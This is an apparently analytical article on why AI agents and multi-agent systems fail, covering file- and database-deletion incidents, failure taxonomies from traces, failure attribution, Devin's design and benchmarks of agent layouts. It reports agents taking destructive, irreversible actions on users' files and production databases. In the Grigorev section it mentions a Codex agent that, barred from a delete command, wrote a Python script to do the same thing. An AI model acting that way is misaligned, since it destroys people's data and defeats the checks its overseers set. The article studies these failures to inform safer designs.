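The usual remedy is a read-after-write check, in which the agent reads the state back after changing it. WinBuzzer, following Gupta's analysis, calls the lack of one the core technical failure. In the three-file example, listing the folder's contents after the first command would have shown that "archive" didn't exist. A listing after the first move would still have caught the error in time, because that move only renamed the notes. The second move destroyed them, so a check at the end of the task would have revealed the loss too late to prevent it.

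Checking after every change adds a tool call, which could nearly double the number of calls in a task that consists mostly of changes. The results also take up space in the context window. Grigorev's alexeyondata post recommends rtk, a tool that shortens command output before it reaches the model and reportedly cuts token use by 60 to 90% for common operations. Savings that large suggest that command output can make up much of a session. However, a filter that drops routine lines could also drop the one that reports a problem.

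But agents don't need to check every change separately. For the 883 photos, Cursor's staff suggested checking the whole batch with a dry run, in which the agent prints all the planned renames without carrying them out and confirms that no two new names are the same. Writing the command so that it fails if the agent's assumption is false takes even less work. As a contributor to a GNU mailing list (2016) explained, `mv one two/.` moves the file "one" into the folder "two" if that folder exists and gives an error if it doesn't. This takes two extra characters and no extra call, although the agent still has to notice the error.

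The value of a check also depends on what the agent reads. If Grigorev's agent had read the state file after unpacking the archive, it would have found the production database listed there, but nothing marking the database as off limits. The agent needed to compare the list with the duplicates it had identified earlier. State can also change after a check, so an agent should check as close as possible to an irreversible action.

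### The limits of undo

Gupta's request to reverse the moves failed because the agent was still acting on its false belief about the file system. It tried to bring files back from a folder that, by his account, had never existed. An agent can undo a rename by renaming the file again, but it can't restore overwritten contents without a copy. Cursor's staff suggested recovery software, since overwritten photos may remain on the disk until something else uses the space, but they rated the chances of recovery as medium.

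The copy also has to be somewhere the agent can't delete it. Many programmers use Git, which stores earlier versions of a project, normally in a folder inside the project. An agent that can delete the project's files can usually delete that folder too. Grigorev expected to restore his database from the previous night's backup, but Amazon's service had deleted the backups along with the database. Amazon still had a snapshot that he couldn't see, and restored it after 24 hours. The higher level of support he bought to get this help added about 10% to his bill. He now exports backups to separate storage and tests every night that they can be restored. Some actions can't be undone. For example, if an agent exposes private data through a security hole, closing the hole doesn't make the data private again.

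### How often agents misread results

Incidents show that agents act on false beliefs, but not how often. A benchmark that scores only the finished task can't measure this, because it counts a misread result and a bad plan alike as failures. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) brings together 27 papers on how agents fail. One of these, a 2025 study of agents that test web services, separates misinterpreting a tool's output from choosing the wrong tool, giving it the wrong input and errors during execution.

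Two 2025 studies measured related problems. In one, web agents succeeded on 40–50% of short tasks but on fewer than 10% when the same tasks came within a longer history, even though the information they needed was still in the context window. The study attributes the failures mostly to agents losing track of the goal and getting stuck in loops, rather than to failing to find the information. In the other, coding agents increasingly reread files and repeated failed tool calls in long conversations. Repeating a failed call suggests that the earlier error had little effect on the agent's next choice, though a retry is sometimes reasonable.

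Albayaydh and colleagues also describe a "verification gap". In a 2026 study of ten leading agents, repeated attempts at a task did not reliably improve results, partly because the agents couldn't tell which attempt had succeeded. An agent could misjudge a read-after-write check in the same way, because it has to interpret the output. A comparison made by ordinary software, such as counting the files before and after, is therefore safer than asking the model whether everything looks right.

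None of these figures measures how often agents misread tool results, and newer models may do better. But the rate would have to be very low to be negligible. If an agent had an independent 1% chance of misreading each result, the chance of at least one misreading in 100 tool calls would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Most misreadings would probably do no harm, since few commands delete anything.

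### One controller, one wrong picture

Each incident involved a single agent rather than a team of agents with different information. As far as the accounts show, Gupta's agent had one context, made all the changes and was responsible for the whole result, so all three forms of unified control were in place. Grigorev's case is slightly less clear, because he supplied the archive while the agent was working. But the agent unpacked it, so the command that replaced the state file should have been in the same history as the later decision to run "destroy". Having the relevant facts in one place did not ensure that either agent connected them.

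A defender of unified control could reply that these were ordinary mistakes, which no way of organising agents is meant to prevent. That is partly fair. A single agent avoids contradictions between several agents' beliefs about a task, and a developer has to add checks to only one process. If several agents were changing the same files, each would also have to check for the others' changes. However, a single agent's beliefs can still be wrong, and there is no other agent that might notice the error. In both cases a person discovered the damage, Gupta by looking on his desktop and Grigorev by finding that the website wouldn't load. A second agent would have helped in the same way only if it had inspected the files or servers itself instead of relying on the first agent's report.

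Grigorev's setup also shows how combining systems can make a mistake more damaging. Claude had advised him to keep the new website in a separate Terraform project, but he put it in the existing one to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Development and production already shared a state file, so one command could delete everything. Afterwards he moved the state file to online storage, where every computer would use the same copy, and gave the new website its own project. He also stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. He told Rootly that blocking particular commands isn't enough, citing a post about a Codex agent that was barred from using a delete command, so it wrote a Python script to do the same thing. He thinks an agent working on anything serious should have no access to the production database.

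## Failures in recorded runs of agent frameworks

Incidents like Gupta's and Grigorev's become public because the damage is striking, so they are a poor guide to what usually goes wrong. Finding that out requires complete logs, or traces, of many runs, including those with unremarkable failures. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presented the first large collection of such traces, which now holds 1,642 from seven frameworks for teams of agents.

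MetaGPT and ChatDev imitate a software company, with agents in roles such as programmer and tester. In HyperAgent, a planner directs specialists that search, edit and run code. In AppWorld, a supervisor directs agents that each operate one app, such as Gmail or Spotify. Magentic-One and OpenManus are general-purpose assistants, and AG2 is a toolkit for building teams of agents. Six of the seven frameworks failed between 41% and 87% of their test tasks, but each was tested on different tasks, so the failure rates can't be used to rank them.

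### How the categories came about

The annotators read more than 150 traces from five frameworks, noted what went wrong, and merged similar notes into categories until further traces added nothing new. They did not start from a list of expected failures. The traces average over 15,000 lines, and each annotator spent more than 20 hours on the analysis.

Three annotators then labelled the same five traces independently to find out whether the categories were clear. Cemri and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa,

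κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where p₀ is the share of labels on which annotators agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The first attempt reached only 0.24. After the annotators had rewritten the definitions, they reached 0.92 on five fresh traces and 0.84 on another five, which average to the 0.88 that the paper reports. On the two frameworks they had held back, agreement was 0.79.

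So people can apply the categories consistently, at least if they helped to write them. But OpenAI's o1 language model labelled most of the collection. It matched the human labels 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. These figures imply that chance alone would produce about 74% agreement, because most failures are absent from most traces. The model missed 23% of the failures that people had marked, and 17% of the failures it reported were not in the human labels.

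### Fourteen failure modes

The table gives each mode's percentage of all recorded failures in the April and October 2025 versions. The April figures come from just over 200 traces.

| Failure mode | What happens | April | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System design** | | **41.8** | **44.2** |
| Disobeying the task | An agent breaks a stated requirement | 11.0 | 11.8 |
| Disobeying the role | An agent acts outside its assigned role | 0.5 | 1.5 |
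| Step repetition | An agent redoes finished work | 17.1 | 15.7 |
| Lost history | An agent loses earlier context | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Unaware of when to stop | An agent doesn't recognise that the task is over | 9.8 | 12.4 |
| **Misalignment between agents** | | **36.9** | **32.3** |
| Conversation reset | The dialogue restarts for no good reason | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Failure to ask for clarification | An agent proceeds on a guess | 11.7 | 6.8 |
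| Derailment | The work drifts away from the task | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Withheld information | An agent doesn't pass on something important | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Ignored input | An agent disregards what another has told it | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| Reasoning–action mismatch | An agent reasons one way and acts another | 14.0 | 13.2 |
| **Verification** | | **21.3** | **23.5** |
| Premature ending | The run stops before the task is complete | 7.8 | 6.2 |
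| Missing or incomplete check | Errors pass because no one looks for them | 6.8 | 8.2 |
| Incorrect check | A check approves a wrong result | 6.7 | 9.1 |

A run can contain several failures, so the 13.2% for reasoning–action mismatch is not the share of runs in which it occurred. Other accounts differ because they draw on different versions. In 2026, for example, Albayaydh and colleagues still gave the April shares of 42% and 37% for the first two groups. The groups moved by only a few points between versions, but ignored input rose about tenfold and failure to ask fell by almost half, so the shares of single modes depend on which traces are in the collection.

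The breakdown of failures in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) is probably a copy rather than a replication. The paper presents it as describing its own agents, which diagnose computer outages. All the percentages match the October ones, even though the tasks and models were different and each agent worked alone. They include 1.9% for ignoring other agents' input, which an agent working alone could hardly do. The paper's counts for individual models and its comparison of successful with failed runs appear to be new.

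### A login that never worked

In four of the modes, components contradict or fail to inform each other: withheld information, ignored input, failure to ask, and reasoning–action mismatch. They occur together in one published trace. A supervisor told a phone agent to log in to the phone app with an email address and a password. The phone agent opened the app's documentation, which described the username as the account's phone number, but entered the email address anyway. The app returned "Invalid credentials". The phone agent told the supervisor that the credentials were incorrect and asked for the right ones, but didn't mention that the username should be a phone number. The supervisor didn't ask what was wrong with the credentials. More failed logins followed, and the team never completed the task.

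Cemri and colleagues use this trace as their example of withheld information, but the supervisor also failed to ask for clarification, and the phone agent's first login contradicted what it had just read. They acknowledge that such failures are hard to diagnose, because when information is missing, one agent may have withheld it, another may have ignored it, or it may have been lost in a long context.

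If the agents had shared information, the supervisor would have had the documentation and could have supplied the phone number needed for the login. But the phone agent had both the documentation and the error message in its own context and still didn't connect them, so a single agent doing the whole job might have got stuck at the same point.

Withheld information, ignored input and failure to ask together make up 9.5% of failures, less than reasoning–action mismatch alone. In a mismatch, the agent reaches a sound conclusion and then does something else. With Gupta's files, by contrast, the actions probably followed from a false belief. Mismatch is classed as misalignment between agents, but it needs only one agent. Jha and colleagues found that mismatch and step repetition were the most common failures in single agents too, with all three models they compared. Merging a team into one agent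 would therefore leave many of the failures classed as misalignment between agents.

### Better designs or better models

Cemri and colleagues tried two fixes on ChatDev without changing its model or the user's request. Clarifying the role descriptions raised its success rate on a set of programming tasks by 9.4 percentage points. Changing the layout to add a check of the program against the task's goals raised it by 15.6 points. The existing reviewers had checked little more than whether the code compiled and had comments, and had approved a chess program that accepted illegal moves.

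Even after the larger gain, ChatDev still failed more than half of the tasks, whether its starting success rate was 25% or 33% (the paper gives both). A clearer request didn't always help. When asked for a standard daily word game, ChatDev wrote one with a small fixed list of words, and it did so again after the user explicitly ruled out a fixed list.

Cemri and colleagues conjecture from these results that better models will not be enough to remove the failures, and they compare agent teams to organisations that fail despite capable staff. The experiments support the weaker claim that design matters when the model stays the same. They do not show how much a better model would achieve with the same design.

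Results from 2026 suggest that both matter. In Jha and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps 36 times and the weaker GPT-OSS-120B 86 times, and Gemini had fewer failures overall. But Claude Opus 4.5, a strong model at the time, abandoned its stated plan in over half of cases. Jha and colleagues then moved the bookkeeping from the model to an ordinary program, which decides which part of the computer system to examine next and records each conclusion, while the model judges one part at a time. If new evidence changes a conclusion, the program has the model judge the neighbouring parts again. This design scored seven times as high on average as the usual loop, on a measure that counts only what most repeated runs get right. It is a form of unified control. Because the controller is an ordinary program rather than a language model, it can't lose the plan, but the model can still misjudge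 the evidence.

Organisation in the ordinary sense did less in experiments by Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. Their agents answer a question separately, read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Letting agents look up evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions. Going from three agents to seven made no significant difference, explicit roles had no detectable effect, and a hierarchy made answers swing less without making them more often right. These were mostly small open models in debates, so the result doesn't refute the gain from ChatDev's role descriptions, but it is a reason not to expect the same gain elsewhere. (Measuring what layout does requires giving the same tasks to differently organised teams.)

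The conjecture is therefore plausible but unproven. Neither 2026 study reran the seven Berkeley frameworks with newer models, which would be the direct test.

### Failing to correct, and failing to understand a colleague

Pitre and colleagues also built their own taxonomy from 3,211 failed debates. Its most frequent group, failure to recover from an error, appears in 94.9% of them, but a debate that contains a mistake and ends with a wrong answer has, almost by definition, not recovered. The comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative, because the labelling model didn't know how any of those had ended. About 91% of the successful debates also contained an error. Faulty reasoning was equally common in failed and successful debates, at 35%, but agents stuck to a wrong framing of the question in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones. They agreed too early in 71% of failed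 debates and 20% of successful ones. Many of these failures began in the second round, when agents first read each other's answers.

Sharing information between agents is not enough if the agents treat agreement as evidence. Teams running copies of one model had fewer communication failures but more failures to recover, a small-scale form of correlated failure that Pitre and colleagues attribute to shared blind spots.

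Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, searched the Berkeley traces for cases in which one agent misjudged another's knowledge, role or intentions. In one case, a programming agent wrote a time as hours and minutes in a field that accepts only a whole number from 0 to 23. The testing agent should have checked the format first, but went straight to testing the schedule. Only 39 of the 242 traces labelled for misalignment between agents contained a clear case, and 28 of those came from MetaGPT running GPT-4o. Ishfaq and Melo tried to train a small model on the 39 cases, but the training barely changed it, so it remains unclear whether agents can learn to judge one another better from recorded failures.

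The Berkeley frameworks also leave out teams whose members work for different people. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that each have a private context and their own user or employer. Some of its failure modes have no Berkeley counterpart, such as an agent never discovering that another has a needed ability, while others are more severe forms of familiar ones. The paper adds that lost history, conversation resets and step repetition do not arise when each agent holds its own context. That claim seems too strong for lost history, because compaction can remove an instruction from a lone agent's context.

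### Finding the decisive step

To repair a team of agents, a developer has to know which agent went wrong and when. Researchers call the task of finding this out failure attribution. They usually look for the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) distinguishes step accuracy, the share of cases in which a method identifies the right step, from agent accuracy, the share in which it identifies the right agent. Identifying the agent is easier, since one agent may take many steps in a run. It is trivial when there is only one agent, though finding the step is still just as hard.

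In *DCFA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyze a run in which a team of agents had to find the character missing from a program. At step 8, a browsing agent returned incomplete definitions of the programming language's operators. At step 9, the orchestrator passed them on without checking them. At step 12, an assistant made up a solution from them, and the team answered "k" when the correct character was a backtick. They name step 12 as decisive because, in their analysis, fixing step 8 or 9 would have helped but not been enough. That judgment depends on what would have happened if a step had gone differently, which the log doesn't show.

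In the phone login case, which step counts as the decisive error depends on how the term is defined. If the supervisor could have supplied the phone number at the start, the decisive error was its first message. However, the published label, "withheld information", places the fault several steps later, with the phone agent.

The usual test for methods that find the decisive step in a failed run is Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed traces with human labels. Wang and colleagues ran several methods on it with six language models. When given the whole trace and asked for the decisive step, the models averaged 21% accuracy on the shorter traces (9 steps on average) and 4% on the longer ones (52 steps on average). Their own method, DCFA, first lists suspicious steps and maps which later steps depended on them. A model then estimates how correcting each suspicious step would change the result.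 DCFA raised average accuracy to 45% on the shorter traces and 21% on the longer ones. The best results with any model were 53% and 24%, respectively.

Even these figures overstate how well DCFA would work in practice, because it receives the correct answer to the task, which a developer investigating a real failure may not have. *BLADE* (2026) withholds the answer from every method it compares, on a newer benchmark with a wider range of team designs. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) found that many guessed steps were more than 30 steps from the true one on the harder traces, though it used a small model. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that step accuracy was markedly lower than agent accuracy for every method it tested. The traces in Who&When come from teams running GPT-4o, as *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026)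 notes, and newer agents may fail in ways that are easier or harder to trace.

### From traces to products

The Berkeley dataset can't show how often agents fail in deployed products. All seven frameworks are open source, the tasks come mostly from benchmarks, and many of the models are old. Companies seldom publish the full logs needed for a similar study of their products. The labels also cover only whether a team of agents completed its task correctly. They don't cover waste, such as when two agents took ten rounds to fetch ten songs that one request could have returned. They don't cover safety either, so a team that reached the right result by unsafe means would count as a success.

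Even within the dataset, the labels don't yield a failure rate per handoff. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) tried to derive one, but each label applies to a whole trace. MetaGPT had a misalignment failure in 63% of its traces. If handoffs fail independently, that implies a failure rate per handoff of 63% with one handoff per trace, but about 22% with four (1 − 0.78⁴ ≈ 0.63). The paper also had to exclude 597 AG2 traces, most of which don't record changes of speaker, and 30 OpenManus traces, in which no agent briefs another. Together these make up 38% of the collection. Ishfaq and Melo also set aside 258 of the AG2 traces because the supposed second agent was a tool that only ran code.

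Estimating how often products fail would require a different sample, drawn at random from ordinary sessions, including successful ones, with a record of every handoff and the user's request.

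## One writer, many advisers: the design of Devin

Without logs from deployed products, the next best source is what their makers write about the design. Walden Yan co-founded Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. His June 2025 essay "Don't Build Multi-Agents" advised developers to rely on a single agent. On 22 April 2026, Cognition (2026) announced that "the landscape is different" and that Devin now used several agents for some kinds of work. Under Yan's revised rule, many agents may advise, but only one should change the code.

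### Two halves of a game

The 2025 essay has two principles. The first is that agents should share full histories, because a short message leaves out the decisions behind it. *Cognition / Devin*, a summary of the essay, explains that a subagent with only such a message can easily misread its task. The second is that actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions lead to bad results. An implicit decision is a choice an agent makes by acting, without stating it. For example, an agent that writes a function that returns zero when a price is missing has decided how the program treats missing prices, and any other agent that uses the function needs to know this.

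Yan's example is a copy of Flappy Bird, a phone game in which the player taps the screen to steer a bird through gaps between green pipes. An orchestrator assigns the background and pipes to one subagent and the bird to another. The first misreads its subtask and builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros. The second builds a bird that doesn't look like part of a game and moves nothing like the original bird. A final agent then has to combine two parts that don't fit together.

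Sending both subagents the original request should prevent the misreading, because each then knows the game is Flappy Bird. But *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart* describes how this second attempt also fails, though less obviously. The bird and the background can still clash visually. The request also doesn't specify how far apart the pipes are or how high a tap lifts the bird, and the game is playable only if the two match. Each subagent has to choose without seeing what the other chose. Copying the whole conversation to both at the start wouldn't help, because they make the conflicting decisions afterwards.

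In 2025, Yan recommended a single agent that takes one step at a time, so that its history includes every earlier decision when it makes the next. For tasks too long for the context window, he proposed a separate model to compress the history into key details, events and decisions. He admitted that this is hard to get right, and the inbox deletion suggests how it can go wrong. He still preferred this design to a team of agents, and *Context Engineering* (2025) quotes him as saying that "running multiple agents in collaboration only results in fragile systems".

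### Why reading divides more easily

Anthropic described its multi-agent research system the day after Yan's essay appeared. A lead agent plans the research, starts subagents that search in parallel, and combines their findings into an answer. On Anthropic's internal evaluation, Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% in relative terms, so a score of 40 would become about 76.

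Anthropic's agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, which makes a team nearly four times as expensive to run as a single agent. Anthropic also found that token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance, a finding cited in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026). Much of the gain may therefore come from using more tokens. But a single agent can't use four times as many tokens on one question if the material overflows its context window, so subagents may be valuable partly because they make the extra token use possible.

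LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* argues that Anthropic and Cognition disagree less than the titles of their articles suggest, because systems that mainly read are easier to build than systems that write. If one subagent looks up a company's directors and another its profits, neither changes what the other will find. But when one agent edits a program, every other agent has to fit its work to the edit. Anthropic's system also has something close to a single writer, since the subagents gather material and the lead agent puts the answer together.

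Reading also involves implicit decisions. One subagent may report profits before tax and another after tax, and if their summaries omit this, the lead agent will compare the figures as if they measured the same thing. But the sources are unchanged, so the lead agent can send a subagent to check them again.

### Advice without edits

By April 2026 Yan had concluded that a limited kind of team works. Cognition describes it as one in which "agents contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded", meaning that one agent makes all the changes, one after another. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), which summarizes the revision, describes three arrangements that Cognition uses: a reviewer, a stronger model to consult, and a manager with workers.

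In the first, one Devin writes code and a separate agent, Devin Review, checks it. By Cognition's own count, the reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each pull request (a set of proposed changes to a project). About 58% of these bugs are severe, such as logic errors and security holes. The figures show that the reviewer finds real problems, but not how reliable it is, since that would also require counts of false alarms and missed bugs.

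The reviewer is an exception to the principle of sharing everything, because it doesn't receive the coding agent's history. Cognition argues that models reason less well in long contexts, and that a reviewer that hasn't read the instructions is freer to question them, for instance when the user has asked for something insecure. The exception is reasonable because the reviewer doesn't edit anything. If it misunderstands the code, the coding agent can reject its mistaken comment. The coding agent knows what the user wanted and decides which comments to act on, which keeps the two agents from looping or doing work that nobody asked for.

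Lyu and colleagues found independent evidence that a fresh context helps. They let a single coding agent work for 8 to 12 hours, until its progress slowed, and then continued from the same code in two ways: one run resumed the old conversation, with compaction, and the other started a new conversation every three hours. The fresh sessions were ahead over the first hour in all six comparisons, but finished clearly higher in only one. In that case, the resumed agent spent its first hour on syntax highlighting, the one open item in its notes, while the fresh sessions tested the program more widely and soon found other faults.

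A fresh context can't remove errors that come from the model itself. Cognition argues that any bias the two agents share would come from training, and it makes the large assumption that this training is good. In the debates that Pitre and colleagues studied, teams running copies of one model were worse at recovering from errors. The coding agent also decides whether to act on criticism of its own work, so a good warning can have no effect.

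The second arrangement pairs a fast, cheap model with a stronger one, which Cognition calls a "smart friend". The cheap model does the work and asks the stronger one for help when it gets stuck. Cognition first tried this in October 2025 with its own model SWE-1.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The pairing saved time and money, but Cognition judged SWE-1.5 "not good enough" for the main role because it was bad at recognising when it needed help and what to ask.

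Two changes to how the models communicate helped. The cheap model now passes on a full copy of its context and asks broad questions such as "what should I do?", because a narrow question may contain its mistake. If the answer depends on a file the cheap model never opened, the stronger model should tell it to read the file and ask again instead of guessing. A later model, SWE-1.6, did better, though not as well as Cognition wanted. The arrangement worked best between two strong models, Claude and GPT, each consulted for what it does best, but most of the savings then disappear. Cognition thinks the remaining problem needs training rather than better prompts. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that teams of agents in general would need such training.

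### A manager with several writers

The third arrangement is for larger jobs, such as a feature that takes ten pull requests. According to Cognition's *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026), a manager Devin divides the job among worker Devins. Each worker has its own virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files, browser and command line, and tests its changes before reporting back. The manager can message, pause or stop the workers. At the end, it resolves any conflicts and combines the results.

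This part of the design strains Yan's rule, which is meant to prevent conflicting decisions, because the workers write code at the same time. Each copy of the code has one writer, and only the manager combines the copies, but the workers can still make conflicting decisions while they work separately. For example, two workers may handle errors differently, and the manager then has to notice the difference from the finished code.

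Cognition's suggested uses mostly avoid the problem. Some largely involve reading, such as checking every page of an application or auditing a codebase for outdated components. Another involves writing: replacing one icon library with another throughout a project. The suggested prompt asks Devin to create a "reusable instruction" before it starts any workers, so that they all apply the same choices. This suits jobs with many similar pieces, but it would be much less useful for Flappy Bird, where the builders discover many of the choices only as they work.

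The harder case is when one worker discovers something the others need to know. According to ZenML, Cognition lists this among its open problems, along with how to pass on context without overwhelming the agent that receives it. The cancelled meeting in the travel example posed the same problem, because the information reached one part of the system while another was already working. Cognition still prefers a hierarchy to a swarm of freely negotiating agents, which it calls "mostly a distraction". However, Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes hundreds of agents working on a single project.

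Isolation makes the system safer. A worker that deletes the wrong files, as Gupta's agent apparently did, damages only its own copy, provided it has no access to anything outside its machine. However, the copies then have to be merged.

### What a clean merge misses

Programmers usually combine separate copies of a program with Git, which compares each copy with the version both started from. If the two copies change different lines, Git keeps both changes. If they change the same lines in different ways, it reports a conflict. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) calls this a textual conflict and distinguishes it from two other kinds that a merge doesn't detect. In a build conflict, the combined program won't compile. In a semantic conflict, it compiles, but the two changes rest on contradictory assumptions.

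*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example of a semantic conflict. A service reads prices from a database. One agent speeds it up with a cache, a store of recently used prices, and makes the existing update function clear a price from the cache whenever the function changes that price. Another agent, working from the original code, adds a function that updates many prices at once and writes them straight to the database. Both changes are correct on their own, and Git merges them without reporting a conflict. But if a customer looks up an item at 100 and the new function then lowers the price to 80, the next lookup still returns 100, because the new function doesn't clear the old price from the cache.

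To measure such failures, Xia and colleagues run the same tests on each change alone and on the two combined. If *F*₁ and *F*₂ are the sets of tests that fail with each change alone, and *F*₁₂ is the set that fails with both, then the number of failures due to the combination is

|*F*₁₂ \ (*F*₁ ∪ *F*₂)|.

A test counts only if it passes with each change alone and fails when the changes are combined. In tasks built around 12 real functions from Django, a popular web framework, a script changed how a function worked while GPT-5.5 wrote code that used the old version. The merged code failed in 105 of 108 runs (97%). When GPT-5.5 received an accurate description of the finished change, 89 of the 108 runs succeeded.

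Combination failures were much rarer with real pull requests. Xia and colleagues took 417 pairs that Django's developers had accepted, had agents redo both halves of each pair separately, and found a combination failure in only one of 834 runs. The 97% figure is high because those tasks were designed to contain a clash. The rate for real pull requests may be too low, because developers had already reviewed them and may have removed the clashes. Neither figure shows how often agents' parallel work clashes before anyone reviews it. The description that fixed most of the failed runs also won't always be available, since nobody can describe a finished change while another agent is still making it.

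### One agent against two

Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested parallel writing more directly in *CooperBench*. Each of their 652 tasks is to add two features to an open-source program. The features are compatible but usually involve overlapping code. In one condition, a single agent builds both. In the other, two agents running the same model each build one in a separate copy of the program and can message each other at any time. The experimenters then merge the copies, using a small model to resolve trivial conflicts, and run the tests for both features.

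| Model | Tasks passed by one agent | Tasks passed by two agents | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) | 27% |

The paper gives the drop as 30% in its abstract and elsewhere as around 50% for the leading models. Calculated from the counts, the drop is 46% across all five models.

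Messages made surprisingly little difference, although agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on them. With an ordinary Git merge, GPT-5's success rate rose from 14% without messages to 20% with them, because the agents avoided editing the same lines. Once the experimenters had used better merging tools, it was 28% either way. Messages had therefore prevented mainly the conflicts that software could fix anyway. (A later benchmark, *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), also passes a pair if any of three merging methods gives working code.)

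In one failed pair, the agents were extending a function that sorts items into groups. One was adding an option to treat "CA" and "ca" as different, and the other an option to reverse the order. They exchanged ten messages, totaling over 3,000 words, mostly about which lines each would edit. To avoid a merge conflict, the second agent added both options, and it reported that the first agent's option was on by default. Neither agent noticed that it should have been off. The default was the kind of implicit decision Yan described.

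Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures by hand. They attributed 42% to an agent that had been told its partner's plan but acted as if its partner weren't doing the work, 32% to agents not doing what they had said they would do, and 26% to poor communication. Better messages alone would therefore not prevent most of these failures.

The benchmark supports Yan's warning about parallel writers, but it tests a team under unfavourable conditions. Neither agent could see the other's assignment or code, no manager was responsible for the result, and the tasks overlapped on purpose. All three forms of unified control were missing, so the drop can't be attributed to the number of writers alone.

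In November 2026, Lyu and colleagues tested a more favourable version, in which OpenAI's Codex built whole programs either alone or with subagents that all edited the same files. The main agent divided the work and combined the results. On randomly drawn tasks, subagents raised the share of tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. For the same money, a single agent did as well or better. The gain is small compared with the average difference of about 7 points between two runs of the same setup on one task, but it appeared with all three generations of the model.

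On average, parallel writing didn't lower scores, contrary to what a strict single-writer rule would predict. It seems tolerable when a main agent is responsible for the result and all the agents work on the same files. But much of the benefit may have come from extra checking. On 16 hard tasks, subagents raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 8.8 points and nearly quadrupled the cost. Telling a single agent to examine the program it had to rebuild before writing code raised the score by 6.7 points and the cost by only half. With the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, which already spent longer checking its work, the gain from subagents fell to 2.8 points. This fits Yan's view that extra agents are more useful for their judgement than for their edits, although only a comparison of several layouts on the same tasks could properly separate the two effects.

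When parallel writing did fail, it was often because the parts didn't work together. In one extra test, Codex had to build an interpreter for the programming language Lua. The main agent built the core and left the nine standard libraries to subagents. Two of the libraries needed access to the core's record of which functions were running, and no agent provided it. The missing access accounted for 69 of the 76 tests that only the single agent's version passed.

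A single writer can also break its own work. In another run, the main agent added an error check that rejected any text followed by a line break, which made every import line invalid. It then ran 27 checks, all on one-line programs, and all passed. Similar breaks, where an edit to shared code rejects valid input for other features, made up 15 of the 27 breaks that Lyu and colleagues could explain in single-agent runs and 15 of the 22 in team runs. They recommend testing the combined program on new inputs, since the writer's own tests tend to miss cases it didn't think of. A reviewer with a fresh context could supply such inputs without editing any code.

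## Five ways of organising agents, compared

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to separate the effect of layout from that of extra computing. They gave a single agent and four kinds of team the same tasks, tools and nominal budget. The first version, from December 2025, tests nine models in five layouts on four benchmarks, for 180 configurations. A revised version adds two benchmarks, bringing the total to 260, and changes what the paper's most quoted numbers mean.

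### The layouts and the budget

- **Single.** One agent works in one loop.
- **Independent.** Three agents work without communicating, and a final step merges their outputs.
- **Centralised.** An orchestrator directs three subagents over several rounds and reviews what they return. The subagents communicate only with the orchestrator.
- **Decentralised.** Three agents debate as peers for three rounds and settle on an answer together.
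- **Hybrid.** An orchestrator directs the agents, which can also exchange some messages with each other.

The models range from GPT-5 nano to GPT-5, from Gemini 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Pro, and from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 4.5, all well behind the leading models of late 2026. In the main comparison, every agent in a team used the same model.

Kim and colleagues report matching the layouts on reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per attempt, and on the maximum number of steps. The matching seems to have been loose. Their appendix allows the single agent 10 steps but the centralised team's three subagents 45 in total (three steps each per round, for five rounds). In practice the single agent averaged 7.2 turns and the centralised team 27.7. The paper's figures for successes per token also imply that the centralised team used about three times as many tokens in total. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does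 Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, found no description of a token limit enforced during each attempt. Since the extra resources went to the teams, they can't explain the teams' losses, but they may explain part of the gains.

### Gains and losses by task

The table gives the single agent's average success rate on each benchmark and the relative change with the best and worst kinds of team. On Finance Agent, for example, +81% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

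| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (questions for a junior analyst) | 34.9% | Centralised, +81% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts across websites) | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9% | Independent, −35% |
| WorkBench (email, calendars and other office work) | 62.9% | Decentralised, +6% | Independent, −11% |
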